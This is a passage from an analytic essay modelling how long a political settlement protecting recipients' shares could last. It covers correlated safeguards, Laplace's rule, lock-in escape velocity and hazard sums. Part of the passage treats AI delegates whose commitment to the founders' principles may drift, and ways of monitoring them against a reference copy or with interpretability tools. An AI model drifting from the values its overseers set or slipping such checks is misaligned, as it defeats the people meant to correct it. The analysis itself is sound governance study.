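For the same individual risks, the settlement is more likely to last if the risks overlap than if they are independent. In the example, the risks over one 20-year term are about 10% from the handover, 4% from factions, 2% from changed beliefs and 1% from AI. If they are independent, the chance that at least one of them ends the settlement in a term is about 16%, and its chance of lasting five centuries is 1%. If factions, changed beliefs and AI only ever strike under leaders who would have broken the settlement anyway, the risk per term falls to 10% and the chance of lasting five centuries rises to 7%.

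An assessor can also overstate the risk by counting one breach twice. If a successor wins office by promising officials the recipients' shares, both the handover and the factions caused the breach, but it should enter the calculation once. If the handover figure already includes half of the three yearly hazards, the corrected chances of keeping the promise are 50% for one century and 3% for five.

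Common causes have the opposite effect on safeguards. Suppose a hostile leader can break the settlement only by getting past a council that can veto him, interpreters who can rule against him and AI forces that can refuse his orders. Each safeguard fails at 10% of handovers. If the failures are independent, all three fail together at 0.1% of handovers, and the settlement has a 98% chance of surviving 25 handovers. Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures have the same cause, a leader who controls appointments to the council, the choice of interpreters and the training of the AI. All three then fail together at about 5% of handovers, and the chance of surviving 25 falls to 28%. Testing the safeguards one at a time would not reveal this difference, because each still fails at 10% of handovers.

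Adding a fourth safeguard under the same leader's control leaves the figure at 28%. Moving one of the existing three out of his control, so that it fails independently of the others, raises it to about 88%. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, point out that when people protect stored minds or data by copying them, the system for detecting and replacing lost copies can be the common cause of failure.

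### How much a clean record proves

The calculation so far treats its inputs as known. An assessor who thinks 0.9 and 0.99 are equally likely would average the two results and get about a 7% chance of lasting five centuries.

As the years pass without a breach, that assessor should become more confident, because each year of survival is evidence against the higher rates. In *The Lindy Effect*, a study of why things that have lasted a long time tend to last much longer, Ord (2023) shows that this can hold even if the true hazard is rising, provided it doesn't rise exponentially. So an assessor who sees only that the settlement has survived could reasonably become more optimistic even while it gets weaker every year.

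A rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a sense of how slowly a clean record builds confidence. If every failure rate is equally likely at the start, then after $n$ handovers without a breach, the chance that the next one brings a breach is

$$\frac{1}{n+2}$$

After five clean handovers, or a century, the chance that the next successor breaks the promise is 14%, still worse than the 10% assumed above. It falls to 10% after eight clean handovers and to 1% after 98, which would take nearly two thousand years. Laplace's starting point is harsh, since it gives the first successor an even chance of breaking the promise. Even so, nobody could justify the 0.99 figure from the record alone within a few centuries. They would have to look at how the group chooses its leaders and what happens to candidates who dislike the settlement.

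A similar argument concerns AI agents, which are less likely to succeed at longer tasks. Ord once suggested that agents fail at a constant rate as they work, but withdrew that view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because their failure rate seems to fall during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that comparing long tasks with short ones can't show whether agents become more reliable as they go or the tasks differ in difficulty. Repeated runs of the same task could distinguish these explanations.

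The dispute makes little difference here. Suppose the AI hazard does decline, at about the rate that some of the fitted curves imply, and the total over the first century stays the same. The chance of lasting five centuries then rises from 1.2% to 1.4%. (The agents in these studies also work on tasks far shorter than a delegate's career.)

### Security that builds on itself

A ruling group might be able to deliberately reduce its hazards over time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill describes a hypothetical world government that uses ten secure years to gain another 20, and those 20 to gain another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

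Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* gives several reasons this gradual approach would be easier than building a permanent institution all at once. The group can spread the cost over time and wait for better technology, and its members don't have to agree at the outset on everything they want to preserve. Some early spending, such as on ways to vet important AI systems, would be a fixed cost, so later gains in stability might be cheap.

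Suppose the settlement benefits from this process too, and faces a 10% risk in each period. Seven periods of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 years add up to 1,270 years, and the chance of surviving them all is

$$0.9^{7} \approx 48\%$$

On this assumption, the settlement has about a 55% chance of still being in force after five centuries, compared with 0.5% if the risk is 10% every decade. But each further period multiplies the chance by 0.9, so it still tends to zero.

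If the risk also halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the result is different in kind:

$$0.9 \times 0.95 \times 0.975 \times 0.9875 \times \cdots \approx 81\%$$

The chance levels off near 81% and stays there however many periods follow.

In general, if $r_i$ is the risk in period $i$ and every $r_i$ is below 1, the settlement has some chance of lasting indefinitely exactly when

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i < \infty$$

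*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) gives the equivalent condition for a civilisation at risk of destroying itself. The civilisation's cumulative hazard over all future time must be finite.

A settlement can be certain to fail eventually even if its risk of failure falls every period. If the risk is 10% divided by the number of the period (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), the sum of the risks grows without limit and the settlement eventually fails. If the risk is 10% divided by the square of that number, the sum is finite and the chance of survival levels off at about 84%. This difference hardly matters to founders who care about centuries. After seven periods, the two settlements have a 77% and an 85% chance of survival. The first doesn't drop below 50% until more than 500 periods have passed, which is far longer than the stars will burn if each period is twice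 as long as the one before.

Eubanks (2008) points out in *Survival Strategies* that a small risk that never falls rules out indefinite survival, no matter how many backups a system has. A constant risk of 0.01% a year from a cause that defeats every safeguard would give the settlement an even chance of lasting about 6,900 years. Eubanks also argues that a system able to rewrite all its own rules cannot, in general, guarantee that it will never drop a rule it means to keep. The argument rests on Alan Turing's proof that no single method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. This doesn't rule out good predictions about a particular system, but because the controlling group can rewrite all its rules, an assessor shouldn't set the remaining risk to zero.

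It is also unclear why the risk to the settlement would keep halving. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that the risk to a whole civilisation might fall as people grow richer, because a little extra consumption becomes worth less to them and their future becomes worth more, so they spend more on safety. This is a fairly convincing reason to expect rich rulers to protect themselves, but a much weaker reason to expect them to protect the recipients' shares, because the rulers wouldn't suffer if the settlement failed.

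### When the wrong ruler becomes secure

A successor who has broken the promise can use the same process. The earlier calculation gave a broken settlement a 5% chance of restoration at each handover, which makes restoration eventually certain. If the new regime halves that chance at every handover, the chance of the settlement ever being restored is only about 10%.

This can happen without anyone planning it. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, also by MacAskill, notes that a group may at first only secure its own power and later start locking in particular laws or values. A ruler might suspend the recipients' shares during an emergency, find that his supporters have come to rely on the income, and then appoint interpreters who will call the suspension lawful.

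Most of the risk therefore falls in the early decades. In the example where the risk halves each period, the first 70 years account for nearly nine-tenths of the total chance of failure. Cutting the first decade's risk from 10% to 5% would raise long-run survival from 81% to 86%. Halving the risk in the seventh period, which lasts 640 years, would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Another way to see this is as a race. *AGI and Lock-in* observes that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will eventually enter one. Suppose the settlement faces the combined hazard from the first example, about 0.88% a year, and each year there is also a 1% chance that the group puts it permanently beyond a leader's reach. The chance that protection arrives before a breach is

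$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.88} \approx 53\%$$

If the group works twice as fast, with a 2% chance each year, this rises to about 69%.

Because yearly risks accumulate, the group has a reason to hurry, but only through temporary arrangements. If an interim council has a 1% chance of failing each year, its chance of failing is 18% over 20 years and 33% over 40. A decision that the group makes once, such as switching on an AI enforcer that nobody can override, is a step hazard. Making it sooner doesn't reduce that hazard, and skipping tests to save time would probably increase it.

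MacAskill proposes a benign version of escape velocity for society as a whole. A global convention might have one month to write a constitution that lasts a year, then use that year to prepare something better. The founders could develop their safeguards in the same way. A simple ten-year arrangement would give them time to design one for the following twenty years, and recipients would keep their shares throughout.

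### Observations that should change the estimate

An assessor watching a real group could start from the figures above and adjust them in response to what happens.

- **Handover probability.** Raise it if a selection body turns down a powerful candidate because he is hostile to the settlement, and he accepts the decision. Lower it if a leader takes power by force or picks his successor alone.
- **Hazard from factions.** Lower it if a faction loses a close contest without having offered anyone the recipients' shares. Raise it if one faction's forces come to outweigh all the others combined.
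- **Hazard from changed beliefs.** Lower it if new members of the governing body support the settlement as strongly as older ones do. Raise it if leaders stop hearing arguments for the recipients' values, even if they still praise the settlement in public.
- **Hazard from AI delegates.** Lower it if overseers compare each new delegate with the reference copy and let the communities check the results. Raise it if the group replaces delegates more often, or if tools that read their internal workings detect doubts about the founders' principles.
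- **Dependence between safeguards.** Assume more of it if one office gains control of any two of the council's appointments, the interpreters and the AI's training. Assume less if a safeguard has stopped a leader who had already captured another.
- **Rate at which the risks fall.** Assume a faster decline if leaders give up a power on the date they promised to, such as an override of the AI enforcer. Assume none if every new security measure protects only the leaders.
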